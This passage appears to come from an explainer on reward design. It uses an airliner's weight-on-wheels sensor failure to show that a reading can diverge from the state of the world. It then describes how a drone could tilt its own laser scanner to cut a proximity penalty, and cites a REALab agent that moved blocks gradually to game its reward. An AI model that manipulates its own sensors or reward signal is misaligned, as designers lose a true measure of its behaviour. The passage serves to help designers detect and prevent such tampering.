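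Conversely, designers can check whether the state of the world can change without changing the reading. When a Tupolev airliner made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

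The drone's penalty for flying too close has a possible weakness of the first kind, because it uses the distance that the drone's own laser scanner measures. If the drone could tilt so that the beam missed a branch, it would lower its penalty without moving away from the branch. A camera on the ground would not have this problem, because the drone's tilt doesn't affect what the camera measures.

This check requires little more than time and a simulator with realistic sensors, but it covers only the actions someone thinks to try. An agent can also combine actions that look harmless individually, as the REALab agent did when it moved the blocks a little at a time. If the designer finds an action that changes only the sensor's reading, she can move the sensor out of the agent's reach or use a second sensor that the action doesn't affect.
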